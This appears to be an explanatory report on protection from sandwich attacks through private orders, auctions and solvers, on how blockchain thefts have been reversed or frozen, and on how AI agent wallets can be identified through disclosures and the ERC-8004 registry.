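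Private orders can take longer to fill. If only one builder has the order and that builder wins half of all blocks, the average wait is two blocks, or 24 seconds. If the builder wins 15% of blocks, the average wait is about 80 seconds. Private services therefore send each order to several builders. Each builder can read the full order, and Ethereum's rules don't stop builders from trading ahead of it. The main deterrent is that the service would stop sending orders to a builder that did.

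### Auctions for the next trade

A large swap leaves a profit for whoever trades next. After the 20,000 USDC purchase in the example pool, an arbitrageur can sell ETH to the pool and make about 142 USDC after the 0.30% fee. This trade, called a backrun, doesn't hurt the first trader, whose swap has already gone through. In an order-flow auction, searchers bid for the right to make it:

1. The wallet sends the signed swap to the auction service.
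2. The service shows searchers some or all of the details.
3. Each searcher replies with a backrun and a bid.
4. The service rejects any bid that would trade ahead of the user and forwards the best of the others to builders.
5. The builder puts the backrun after the swap and pays the user a share of the bid, typically 90%.

If competition pushes the winning bid to 140 USDC, the trader gets back 126 USDC, well over half of the 198 USDC lost to price impact.

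Searchers need enough information to plan a backrun, but the same information could help them plan a sandwich. Flashbots lets users choose which hints about an order to reveal. MEV Blocker shows searchers orders without their signatures and mixes in AI-generated fakes, so a bot may trade ahead of an order that doesn't exist. Blink shows whole transactions, but only to searchers it has approved. A fourth service, Merkle, did the same until it merged with Blink in 2026.

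Vinyas and Janicot (2025), in *Private MEV Protection RPCs*, sent 273 identical transactions through each of MEV Blocker, Flashbots, Blink and Merkle in December 2024 and January 2025. Swaps sent through MEV Blocker earned an average refund of 0.0035 ETH, about $12 at the time, compared with 0.0009 ETH through Flashbots. Blink and Merkle refunded nothing, but they pay refunds only to customers who have registered for an API key. None of the swaps between ETH and USDC was backrun on any service, because those pools were too deep for one ordinary trade to shift the price much.

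Vinyas and Janicot's ranking is less reliable than the finding that most swaps earn no refund. Both work for CoW DAO, which helped build MEV Blocker, and their closing summary reports a refund for Flashbots almost twice as large as the one in their detailed results.

### How much trading is private

Estimates of private trading on Ethereum range from a third to nearly all of it, depending on what they count:

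| Period | What was counted | Private share |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | All transactions | 31.8% |
| February 2025 | All transactions | 50.1% |
| November and December 2024 | Swaps | about 71% |
| Spring 2026 | Trades on decentralised exchanges | 85% |
| Spring 2026 | Dollar volume of those trades | 95% |

The figures up to early 2025 come from Mancino and Rezzoli, and the 71% follows from their counts. The 2026 figures come from the Flashbots forum post *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*.

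The count of all transactions includes ordinary payments, which have little reason to be private because nobody can sandwich them. Counting only trades excludes these payments but gives a $50 swap the same weight as a $5 million one. The private share is higher still when measured by volume, because large traders have more to lose. If the 15% of trades that are public make up 5% of volume, the average public trade is less than a third the size of the average private one.

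These measures are easy to confuse. Vinyas and Janicot write that 80% of activity in decentralised finance uses private endpoints. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on MEV, quotes the figure without limiting it to decentralised finance, so it seems to describe all of Ethereum.

The share of trades made privately overstates how many ordinary people are protected, because bots also trade privately. In Mancino and Rezzoli's data, about 99% of the closing trades in sandwich attacks were private. Still, Heimbach and colleagues find that the public share of swaps fell from 60% in mid-2023 to less than 20% in mid-2026.

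### Sandwich attacks on private orders

Mancino and Rezzoli confirmed 2,932 sandwich attacks on private transactions in November and December 2024. The victims lost $409,236 in total, and the median loss was about $27. One bot made about 65% of the attacks. Etherscan, a website for looking up transactions, links that bot's address to jaredfromsubway.eth.

Mancino and Rezzoli found that bots sandwiched about 1 in 2,800 private swaps, compared with 1 in 30 public swaps. The real difference in risk is smaller, because the private swaps include many made by bots, which are hard to sandwich.

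Heimbach and colleagues think the figure of 2,932 is too high. Both studies used an archive of public transactions that had outages, and public orders that arrived during an outage look private. Their own count also leaves out bots that mainly attack public orders, which would probably exclude the bot behind 65% of Mancino and Rezzoli's cases. Between July 2023 and June 2026, they found 30,607 attacks on private Ethereum orders by seven bots. Similar code and shared funding suggest that one operator ran all seven and made about $255,000 after fees.

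The attackers seem to have known about the orders without controlling their position among other transactions. A median of 58 other transactions came between the bot's purchase and the victim's, and 131 between the victim's purchase and the bot's sale, whereas sandwich attacks on public transactions usually have none. No builder's blocks contained a clearly disproportionate share of the attacks, which makes a leak from a particular builder unlikely.

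Order-flow auctions are a more likely source, since about 63% of the victims' transactions appeared in the records of at least one. In some cases, a searcher could have combined information from two auctions, Flashbots and MEV Blocker. Flashbots publishes a double hash of each order, which is the hash of the transaction's hash. MEV Blocker shows the order's details and its single hash, but hides real orders among fakes. A searcher can hash each MEV Blocker hash again and look for the result in the Flashbots feed. A match means the order is real. Each service's protection works when used alone, but can fail when a wallet sends the same order to both.

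Blink's approved searchers didn't need this trick, because they saw everything. Blink appears in the records for 62% of the victims that Heimbach and colleagues could link to an auction. That doesn't prove Blink searchers carried out the attacks, since the same orders may have leaked elsewhere.

Many victims had also risked attack by showing their orders to searchers when they had no chance of a refund. Where the bot bought in the same block as the victim, Heimbach and colleagues could rule out a profitable backrun, and so a refund, for 62% of victims, usually because one of the tokens traded in no other pool. They recommend that auctions keep such orders hidden.

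Private orders can also become public by accident. Occasionally a validator publishes a block too late and the network discards it, but by then anyone can read its contents. Bots later sandwiched 2,875 private transactions exposed this way. The median attacker made a profit of $37 when the order had appeared only in the discarded block, but just one cent when it had also reached the public mempool, because of competition.

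### Batch auctions on CoW Swap

Instead of sending a swap, a trader can also sign an intent, which states the result they want, such as "sell 20,000 USDC for at least 9.80 ETH". Specialists called solvers compete to find the route, and the winner submits the transaction.

CoW Swap collects open intents into batches. Suppose that Ana wants to sell 20,000 USDC for ETH while Ben wants to sell 6 ETH for USDC, and that the only pool is the example pool. Ignoring fees, the auction runs as follows:

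1. Ana and Ben sign their orders, each with a minimum, and send them to CoW Swap's server. Nothing has reached the mempool yet.
2. The server sends the batch to the solvers.
3. A solver notices that the two orders partly cancel out. It proposes a single price of about 2,008 USDC per ETH, at which Ana buys all of Ben's 6 ETH for 12,048 USDC. Her remaining 7,952 USDC go to the pool, which sells her another 3.96 ETH at the same average price.
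4. If no other solver offers the traders more, this solver wins and settles both orders in one transaction.

Ana receives 9.96 ETH, compared with 9.90 if she had traded with the pool alone. Ben receives 12,048 USDC instead of 11,928. Both get the same price, called the uniform clearing price, so it makes no difference whose order came first. A bot can't sandwich the 6 ETH that pass directly from Ben to Ana. But the solver still has to protect the 7,952 USDC that go through the pool, for example by sending the transaction privately.

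Direct matches between traders' orders are rare in practice. *Execution Welfare Across Solver-based DEXes* (Yuminaga, Chen and Sui, 2025) cites a study that found their benefit negligible, and more than 85% of the CoW Swap trades in its own data went through AMM pools. Solvers mainly serve traders by comparing pools, which a careful trader's own software could also do. Since May 2025, several solvers have been able to win different orders in the same auction, so one good match no longer decides who fills the other orders.

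### Dutch auctions on UniswapX

UniswapX, a separate service built by Uniswap's developers, handles each order individually and calls its solvers fillers. Its server first requests rough quotes from them. After the trader signs, the server requests firm quotes, and the best bidder gets the first chance to fill the order. If that bidder doesn't fill it, a Dutch auction begins, in which the amount the trader will accept falls step by step until someone takes the order.

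Suppose Ana offers 20,000 USDC for 10.00 ETH, and the amount of ETH she will accept falls by 0.01 per block to a minimum of 9.80. Including costs, one filler can obtain ETH at 2,005 USDC per ETH and breaks even at 9.975 ETH, while another can obtain it at 2,012 and breaks even at 9.940.

| Ana receives (ETH) | First filler's profit (USDC) | Second filler's profit (USDC) |
|---|---|---|
| 9.98 | −10 | −80 |
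| 9.97 | 10 | −60 |
| 9.95 | 50 | −19 |
| 9.94 | 70 | 1 |
| 9.80 | 351 | 282 |

The first filler would like to wait, but it could lose the order to its rival at 9.94 ETH, so it should act at 9.95 ETH at the latest. Ana then does better than she would in the pool. Without a rival, the first filler could wait until the price fell to her minimum of 9.80 ETH, and she would do no better than the victim of a sandwich attack at 1% tolerance.

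### Do solvers give better prices?

Yuminaga and colleagues compared trades made on CoW Swap, UniswapX and 1inch Fusion between August 2023 and February 2024 with what a single Uniswap pool would have paid. For ETH-USDC trades worth more than 100 ETH, all three services beat the v2 pool by at least 1%. Against the deeper v3 pool, large trades gained more than 20 basis points on CoW Swap, 5 to 10 on 1inch Fusion and up to 10 on UniswapX. Trades below about 5 ETH on UniswapX gained nothing or did slightly worse.

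These comparisons favor solvers. Most trading software already splits a large order across several pools, while the benchmark used only one. The data also leave out orders that no solver filled, and any cost of waiting. Part of the improvement came from subsidies. CoW Swap was giving solvers about 16 million of its own tokens a year, and 1inch was giving them about 10 million of its own.

A few firms do most of the solving. Between August 2023 and February 2025, the trading firms SCP and Wintermute handled more than 90% of UniswapX's volume. CoW Swap was more competitive, with its largest solver handling 25%. *Incentives and Market Structure in Intent-Based Exchanges* (Zhang, 2026) examines a December 2025 rule change that tied the maximum reward for solvers to the fees CoW Swap earned on their trades. The largest solver's average share rose from 29.6% before the change to 39.5% afterwards.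 Concentration fell among orders below $10,000 and rose most among those above $100,000, where a firm with its own stock of tokens has the biggest advantage.

Zhang found no change in the prices traders received, but the study could only have detected a change of about 7 basis points or more. Even large trades on UniswapX gained less than 10 basis points over the v3 pool, so a less competitive auction could have removed most of a benefit of that size without showing up in the data. The overall rise in concentration came mostly from one solver, so the reward rule may not be its only cause.

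### A bad limit on a $50 million order

A solver must pay the trader at least the signed minimum, but the program does not check whether that minimum is sensible. The $50 million swap on Aave's website in March 2026, which earned the builder Titan a large sum, was an intent on CoW Swap.

The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems* (2026) describes a trader who wanted to exchange $50.4 million of a dollar token for Aave's own token, AAVE. The best quotes from solvers were worth $5 million to $6 million, already a loss of about 90%, but CoW Swap's server rejected them because an outdated setting capped the gas a route could use. The only quote that passed was for about 329 AAVE, worth about $36,000. The website used that quote to set the order's minimum and warned of a 99.9% price impact, which the trader accepted by ticking a box on a phone.

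Competition between solvers could have saved part of the money. One solver found a better route and won two auctions in a row, but it never submitted the transaction and then stopped bidding. CoW Swap had no way to detect this. A weaker solver filled the order through a pool that held about $73,000. The transaction also seems to have leaked from a private endpoint, since Etherscan labelled it as seen before it was included in a block. According to figures from the analytics firm Arkham, a bot made about $9.9 million by sandwiching it.

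Nobody has shown that the solver that gave up did so deliberately or gained from it. To discourage unreliable quotes, CoW Swap had already begun in August 2025 to pay a solver for a quote only if it later filled the order on terms at least as good as those quoted. This rule gives solvers a reason to honor their quotes, but it doesn't compensate traders when they don't.

Aave blamed the shallow market. yyctrader reports in *CoW Swap Points to Legacy Code and Solver Failures in $50M Loss* that Aave attributed the loss to price impact, not slippage, because the trader could see the terrible price before signing. That is correct, so neither a lower slippage tolerance nor a private connection would have prevented most of the loss. CoW Swap accepted more of the blame and called a confirmation box "a blunt instrument" for an order of that size.

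Aave now blocks swaps with a price impact above 25% unless the user turns the block off in the settings. This would have stopped the $50 million order, but the limit is loose. In the example pool, a trader could still spend about 667,000 USDC on ETH worth 500,000 USDC.

### Blockchains without a public mempool

Some blockchains never show pending transactions to everyone. Base and Arbitrum, two networks built on Ethereum, each have one server, called a sequencer, that receives and orders all transactions. Monad, like Solana, sends transactions directly to upcoming validators. Tron has a public mempool, but its validators are supposed to process transactions in the order they arrive, so a bot can't pay to go first.

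Heimbach and colleagues counted sandwich attacks under each system from July 2023 to June 2026. The Ethereum row covers only private orders:

| Blockchain | Sandwich attacks | Bots | Profit after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | 28.0 million | 8,631 | $345 million |
| Tron | 38,567 | 12 | $643,000 |
| Ethereum | 30,607 | 7 | $255,000 |
| Base | 1,889 | 4 | $2,400 |
| Arbitrum | 0 | 0 | – |
| Monad | 0 | 0 | – |

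Hiding orders protects traders well on Base and Arbitrum, but they must trust the sequencer's operator and software. In August 2023, a fault on Base exposed pending transactions for about two weeks, and one bot carried out 202 sandwich attacks before engineers fixed the fault. Monad has a clean record so far, but that may not last, because it opened only in November 2025 and uses much the same system as Solana.

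Tron says its ordering rule stops about 98% of front-running. Heimbach and colleagues dispute this because the bots they found made money on 74% to 96% of their sandwich attacks. But those percentages exclude attempts in which the bot failed to buy before the victim, so they don't show how often the rule works.

On Solana, the leak of pending trades to sandwich attackers seems to have moved from validators to trading apps. In early 2024, half of all attacks were in blocks from validators with unusually many sandwiches. Large investors and the Solana Foundation then withdrew their support from suspect validators, and by the end of 2025 that share had fallen to 2%. But the attacks continued, and most victims were now concentrated among users of a few trading apps. Users of one app, Axiom, have made up more than 37% of victims since the spring of 2025, at least 13 times the app's share of swaps.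 Counting only attacks with a single victim roughly halves that excess.

About 98.5% of the sandwiched transactions from the trading app Axiom carried a protective marker that forbids anyone to trade ahead of them. But the marker applies only within bundles handled by the software company Jito, and most of the attackers seem to have used another route. Apps like Axiom also handle many obscure tokens in shallow pools, where sandwich attacks are most profitable, so the high number of victims doesn't prove that the apps leak orders.

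Some validators may still be selling early access to the trades they receive, at prices that start at 10 SOL (about $1,000) a month, according to an investigation by Andrei Vacariu of Corvus Labs reported in *Quants are paying $4,000 a month to front-run Solana trades* (Wise, 2026). If so, the buyers may use the information mainly for arbitrage, which would explain why so few sandwich attacks now cluster around particular validators.

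### Why companies offer protection

Builders pay for private orders because these orders, like exclusive deals with searchers, help them outbid rivals. MEV Blocker charges each builder a weekly fee based on the number of blocks it wins, and shares part of the income with the wallets that supply the orders. Blink instead asks builders for 90% of the priority fee on each transaction, plus the proceeds of the backrun. Vinyas and Janicot say this arrangement can delay an order, because the builder has less reason to include it. At the time of their study, Flashbots showed orders to its own builder first.

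A wallet company can earn money by choosing where to send its users' orders, and the service that pays it most may not protect them best. US brokers may also take payment for orders, but they have a duty to seek the best price for the customer. A wallet company that only passes on signed transactions generally has no such duty, and users rarely know which service it has chosen.

Intent services charge traders more directly. CoW Swap introduced a fee of 2 basis points in December 2025, and Aave's website added 25 basis points on top of CoW Swap's service. The trader in the $50 million swap paid a fee of $110,368, about three times the value of the tokens received. For ordinary orders, 25 basis points is well above the average of about 7 that public orders lose to sandwich attacks. The fee also pays for routing and convenience, but a trader who uses such a service only to avoid sandwich attacks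 may pay more in fees than they would have lost to the attacks.

### Who is still exposed

On Ethereum, the traders most at risk from sandwich attacks are those who still send public orders for obscure tokens, whose shallow liquidity pools make even small orders worth attacking. Sending orders publicly can also put traders at a disadvantage because, according to research cited in *SoK*, builders systematically favour private transactions. On Solana, even traders who chose an app with protection and turned it on are at risk.

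Liquidity providers gain nothing from any of these services. The arbitrageurs who profit from a pool's outdated price use private connections too, and a backrun auction gives part of that profit to the trader who moved the price, not to the pool.

The services also do not correct a trader's preferences. They can make each round of circular trades cheaper, but an agent with circular preferences would still pay to end up where it started.

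An AI trading agent's protection depends mostly on its developer. The model may choose the token and the amount, but the code around it determines whether the order goes to a public endpoint, a private one or a solver. A difference in that one setting can cause two agents with the same model and instructions to lose very different amounts to bots.

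## Can a loss on a blockchain be reversed?

An ordinary user can't undo a transaction once it is final, but developers, validators, token issuers and courts have sometimes returned or frozen stolen money, usually after thefts worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Changing the ledger after The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund run by a program on Ethereum. It had raised 12.7 million ETH, about 14% of all ETH, from 11,000 investors, according to bad.technology's *The DAO Hack*. On 17 June 2016, an attacker took 3.6 million ETH, then worth about $60 million, by making the program repeat a withdrawal before it updated the attacker's balance.

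Ethereum recovered the money 33 days later through a hard fork, a change that every computer on the network must adopt to stay on the same ledger. The fork moved ETH from a list of accounts to a recovery contract and, unlike most hard forks, left the blockchain's rules unchanged, as Detrio (2017) explains in *EIP-779*. The theft and all other past transactions stayed on the ledger. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, put the amount moved at about 12 million ETH, including funds that friendly hackers had withdrawn to protect them. Investors could then claim their ETH from the contract.

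Nobody had clear authority to decide whether to fork Ethereum. Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork* that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single organisation could make the choice. Developers lobbied for the fork, and about 85% of miners were working on the new version when it began. Fortune (2016) reported that opponents complained of conflicts of interest. They kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

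The fork could work because the stolen ETH was still in a few known contracts. If the thief had sold it to thousands of buyers, the developers would have had to take it from those buyers.

### Validators and councils that can move funds

On 22 May 2025, an attacker drained about $223 million from Cetus, a DEX on the blockchain Sui. About $61 million had reached Ethereum before Sui's validators began refusing the attacker's transactions, according to CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*. The other $162 million, or 73%, remained frozen on Sui.

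Refusing transactions stopped the thief from spending the money but didn't return it. Sui Foundation's *SIP 68* proposed a software upgrade that would allow two special transactions to move the money from the thief's addresses to a wallet controlled jointly by Cetus, the foundation and the security firm OtterSec. The thief's addresses and the destination would be written into the code. Each validator's vote was weighted by the tokens staked with it, and Sui told other token holders that they could take part by moving their stake to a validator who shared their view.

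The vote closed on 29 May, after two of the planned seven days. Validators with more than 90% of the stake had voted yes and less than 1% had voted no, probably out of concern for decentralisation, The Defiant reported. Cetus covered the rest of the loss from its reserves and a loan from the foundation.

Arbitrum has a smaller group with similar power, its 12-member Security Council. Any nine members can change Arbitrum's core contracts in an emergency. The council used this power in April 2026, after attackers forged a message to obtain $292 million of unbacked tokens from a project called Kelp DAO and used them as collateral to borrow real ETH. About $71 million of that ETH ended up on Arbitrum.

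Three days after the theft, the council changed the contract that passes instructions from Ethereum to Arbitrum so that the council could act for the attacker's address without the attacker's key. It moved 30,766 ETH and restored the old contract in the same transaction. *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, quotes a council member who said the decision followed "countless hours of debates". The council also had input from law enforcement.

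The council had recovered 24% of the stolen value, but it was not clear who should get it. Arbitrum said only a vote of its token holders could release the ETH, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). Then people who had won a 2015 court judgment against North Korea claimed the ETH as North Korean property, and a New York court blocked the transfer, ForkLog reported. By then, other crypto projects and their founders had raised more than $300 million for a relief fund for Kelp's users.

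### Freezing dollar tokens

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.36 billion from Binance, the largest theft in crypto's history. Binance told reporters that the hackers seem to have got in through an engineer's laptop (Martin, 2026, *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds*).

Some of the stolen funds were dollar tokens, whose issuers can block any address that holds them. Thirty-seven minutes after the main theft, Tether froze 971 million USDT, and three minutes later Circle froze 823 million USDC, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). The hackers still had more than 420,000 ETH and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion, which have no issuer to freeze them.

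Arbitrum's council used its override again on 30 October, taking 8,425 ETH and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own ARB tokens from an address linked to the theft, according to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026). Together these were worth about $31 million, or 0.5% of the total. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reported that in December, votes in favour of giving them to Binance exceeded the required minimum of 150 million ARB.

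The recovery rate for this one theft depends heavily on what counts as recovered:

| Definition | Amount | Share of the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen by Tether and Circle within 40 minutes | $1.8 billion | 28% |
| Frozen by the next day, according to Binance | about $3 billion | 47% |
| Recovered or frozen by 1 December | $2.86 billion | 45% |
| Covered by Binance's promise to its customers | $6.36 billion | 100% |

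The first three amounts include money that the owners have not yet got back. The last amount comes from Binance's own funds, so the thief may keep the stolen tokens even if no customer loses anything.

### Deals with the thief and orders from a court

Some attackers agree to return part of the money if they can keep the rest. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to inflate the price of MNGO, the token of the lending and trading platform Mango Markets, and used his position as collateral to withdraw about $110 million. He later returned $67 million, or 61%, in a settlement with Mango's token holders, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*. The settlement did not bind prosecutors, who still charged him.

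Courts can force the return of stolen money if someone within their jurisdiction controls it. In February 2022, thieves took $320 million from Wormhole, a service that moves tokens between blockchains, and later deposited some of it in a program called Oasis. In 2023, the High Court in London ordered the company behind Oasis to use a flaw in the program to take the tokens back. The law firm Travers Smith understands that the company never meant to have that ability.

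Binance also obtained a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion from a court in Abu Dhabi, according to DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*. A judge there then gave the defendants six weeks to hand over any stolen funds they held, according to Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026). The recovered assets will be kept separate while the court decides who owns them. These orders do not help recover ETH from a wallet whose owner ignores the court.

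### Is it a crime to exploit a program's rules?

Eisenberg argued that his trading strategy was legal because Mango's program allowed everything he did. A jury convicted him of wire fraud, commodities fraud and market manipulation in 2024, but Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions in 2025.

Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a falsehood that could affect the victim's decision, and the judge found none. Mango had no terms of service, no evidence showed that its "borrow" button obliged anyone to repay, and the program calculated the collateral's value itself. The judge threw out the commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place, which leaves open whether the trades were illegal manipulation. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) adds that the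 court judged Eisenberg's trades on other platforms by their effect on the wider market, so he could not use Mango's code to justify them.

Prosecutors have appealed the wire fraud acquittal. In a December 2025 filing, they argued that "borrow" plainly implies an intention to repay and that Mango's user guide set conditions for borrowers, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*.

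In a second case, in April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million from sandwich bots in 12 seconds. They ran an Ethereum validator and lured the bots into trades. A bug in a relay, a server that passes blocks from builders to validators, let them see the bots' trades earlier than a validator normally can and replace those trades with a version that favoured the brothers.

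A jury deadlocked in 2025, and Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers on 16 November 2026. According to *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026), they had sent the relay a block header with false entries, but those entries did not affect what the relay did. The result might have been different if the relay had relied on a falsehood. Clarke also described Ethereum as a "highly adversarial environment with no terms of use" and compared the case with Eisenberg's, according to *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026). She said she was not deciding whether the brothers' conduct was moral or broke other laws, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*.

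The two acquittals make it harder to prove wire fraud when a program has no terms of use and nobody made a material false statement to it, but they don't make all exploits legal. In October 2026, another Manhattan jury took about two hours to convict a security consultant of fraud and money laundering over $53 million stolen from a DEX, according to Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*. Prosecutors said he had exploited bugs in the exchange's software. Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told* reported that his lawyers argued the government couldn't show "whose fingers were on the keyboard". The verdict is therefore weak evidence on whether the code can be a defence.

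### The dispute over "code is law"

People who say "code is law" hold that any action a blockchain program allows is legitimate. This appeals to them because everyone faces the same rules and nobody can choose which victims to rescue. In 2016, opponents of the Ethereum fork argued that any forced change would undermine this principle, even one that reversed a crime or corrected an accidental error.

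Later cases lend some support to their worry about discretion. After Arbitrum's council showed that it could move tokens without a key, other creditors sought the ETH it had seized. Travers Smith points out that many Arbitrum users may not have known about this power, and that a council could trace stolen funds wrongly and take an innocent person's tokens.

The prosecutors in Eisenberg's case argue that a blockchain program is not special. They compare it to the software a bank uses to approve loans, and note that people could change or pause Mango's program and did so after the exploit. Travers Smith also doubts that a court would treat code as the whole agreement between a platform and its users, even if both had wanted that.

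Users haven't generally abandoned a blockchain for breaking the principle either. The version of Ethereum that reversed the DAO theft kept the name and most of its users. Some platforms, including Aave and the Solana derivatives exchange Drift, are also adding written terms. Both acquittals relied partly on the absence of such terms, so a person who exploited one of these platforms might have a weaker defence.

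### Which losses come back

The main cases differ widely in how much anyone got back or froze:

| Theft | Amount taken | Share returned, seized or frozen | Who acted | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | $60 million | Nearly all | Developers and miners | 33 days |
| Mango, 2022 | $110 million | 61% | Attacker and token holders | Within days |
| Cetus, 2025 | $223 million | 73% | Validators | 7 days to approve |
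| Kelp, 2026 | $292 million | 24% | Arbitrum's council | 3 days |
| Binance, 2026 | $6.36 billion | 28% | Tether and Circle | 40 minutes |

These cases can't be used to estimate the typical recovery rate, because they are well known partly for the recoveries. They do suggest that people are more likely to act when a theft is large and well publicized, and that how much they can save depends on where the money is by then. Investigators were tracking the Binance funds within a day, but more than a third of the total was already in ETH and bitcoin. In April 2026, attackers took $285 million from Drift, quickly moved it from Solana to Ethereum and laundered it. Drift's users were instead promised claims on a recovery pool, to which Tether committed $127.5 million.

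A sandwich attack meets almost none of the conditions for a rescue. The average loss on Ethereum is about $22 per sandwiched trade, too little to justify hiring a lawyer or calling an emergency meeting. Solana's sandwich bots have made more in total than the thieves took from Cetus or Kelp, but that total is spread over 28 million attacks. Each victim had also signed an order that allowed the worse price, so validators would have no stolen tokens to freeze.

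None of the recoveries described here reversed an AI agent's mistaken trade or transfer. When an agent sends tokens to the wrong person, as one called Lobstar Wilde did in 2026, its signature is still valid. The owner can ask the recipient to return the tokens, or sue if the recipient can be identified. If the tokens were USDC or USDT, the issuer might freeze them, but it would first need a reason to believe the owner's account over the recipient's.

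## How can an AI agent's wallet be recognised?

A transaction from an AI agent's wallet looks like any other, because the signature doesn't show whether a language model, a fixed script or a person chose the trade. A script that buys ETH whenever the price falls 5% leaves the same record on the ledger as a model that decides on the same purchase by reasoning.

Researchers therefore rely on addresses that projects disclose, a public registry of agents, patterns in the transactions, or technical proof of which program ran.

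### Addresses that projects disclose

The simplest method is to take a project's word for it. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, started with about 1,900 AI-branded crypto projects, classified 1,035 as investment agents and examined ten closely. They chose the ten for their size and variety, not at random, and graded them by how much of their trading outsiders can see:

| What outsiders can see | Projects |
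|---|---|
| Public wallet addresses | AIXBT, Axelrod, Eliza, Alpha Arena |
| Dashboards or posts, but no addresses | Numerai, Truth Terminal |
| No public agent wallets | Axal, Giza, TrueNorth, Surf |

Yu and colleagues could not confirm that software traded without a person's approval, even for the four projects with public wallets. Only Axelrod, Eliza and Alpha Arena actively traded pooled money. The fourth, AIXBT, mainly gives investment advice. Eliza runs on ElizaOS, an open-source framework in which trading is an optional plugin, and outsiders can't see which plugins a particular agent uses.

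Anyone who relies on disclosure can therefore mistake a person for an agent. They will also miss many agents, because projects such as Giza work through their users' own wallets and have no public treasury to check. Giza had 30,000 agents in late 2025.

### How ERC-8004 identifies agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for giving AI agents public identities, and it went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, describe its three registries:

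- The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token, which can link to a file listing the agent's name, description and services.
- The Reputation Registry stores ratings, which anyone except the agent's owner or operator can submit.
- The Validation Registry is meant to store independent checks of an agent's work.

Whoever holds the identity token owns the agent, but the agent may trade from a different address. The registry separately records an address for the agent's payment wallet. The recorded address is initially the owner's, and the owner can change it by providing a signature from the new wallet. If the token is transferred, the registry clears the recorded address.

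For safety, an owner might keep an agent's identity in a secure wallet and give the software the key to a separate wallet with a small trading balance. Platforms also register agents for other people. On Base, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. Another platform, Olas, keeps 605 in a shared contract. Treating these owners' transactions as the agents' own would produce the wrong trading record. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that a different standard, ERC-6551, avoids this problem by giving the identity token its own wallet.

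### Most registered identities show little sign of an agent

Xiong and colleagues examined all 173,473 identities registered on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. They scored each registration file on seven points, such as whether it had a valid name and listed a service. They also checked whether the owner had updated the entry or replied to ratings after setting it up. Combining the two gives four types:

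| Type | Registration file | Later activity by the owner | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Below the median score | No | 49.5% |
| Templated and inactive | Above the median score | No | 47.0% |
| Thin but active | Below the median score | Yes | about 2.6% |
| Genuine | Above the median score | Yes | 0.9% |

The "empty" share is high partly because the method splits the files at the median, which puts roughly half of them in the lower group however good they are. The figures for each blockchain imply that only about a quarter of all identities had no link to a file.

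The 0.9%, or about 1,600 identities, isn't a count of working agents either, because an agent that trades every day counts as inactive if its owner never edits its registration. Someone who keeps updating a well-written entry can also count as genuine without running a model. About 7% of identities passed a less demanding test, which required a valid file listing at least one service. The share ranged from 3% on Ethereum to 15% on Base.

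The descriptions are also weak evidence. On BNB Smart Chain, 91.2% of identities with a usable description advertised trading, but two templates accounted for most of those descriptions.

*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) documents the first 10,000 registrations, all made within 7.7 hours on launch day. They belonged to 394 wallets, and the ten largest owners held 51.4%. No file was linked in 7,856 of the registrations, and only 72 of the other 2,144 linked to a file that Liu's software could read. These early registrations, which included up to 182 identities created in one transaction, are a poor guide to later ones. By May, 29.3% of Ethereum's identities had a valid file.

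Ratings don't help identify the real agents. Xiong and colleagues found that at least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task. The median cost of submitting a rating on Base was $0.0027. In Liu's data, a single address had submitted 645 of the 980 ratings.

### What registered agents' wallets do

In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with agents' identities and then looked for their transactions. They sampled 746 identities on Celo, Base and BNB Smart Chain that advertised a service using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI models use outside tools. For each identity, they looked up the agent's wallet in the registry, or used the owner's address if there was no separate wallet.

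This gave them 605 different wallets, of which 445 sent at least one successful transaction between 1 January and 1 August 2026. Jin and colleagues sorted the transactions by the instruction at the start of the data field and checked the remainder against a database of DEX trades:

| Type of transaction | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DEX trades | 13,079 | 15.0% |
| Token transfers | 10,521 | 12.0% |
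| Transfers of the blockchain's own currency | 9,780 | 11.2% |
| Permissions for a program to spend tokens | 8,146 | 9.3% |
| Lending and other identified calls | 423 | 0.5% |
| Unclassified | 45,410 | 52.0% |

The active wallets made an average of 29 identified DEX trades each in seven months, though some unclassified transactions may also be trades. Owners may have made some of the identified trades themselves, because an owner can use the same address for personal and agent transactions. An MCP service is a tool for other people's models, so its wallet may belong to a company that sells market data rather than to a trading agent.

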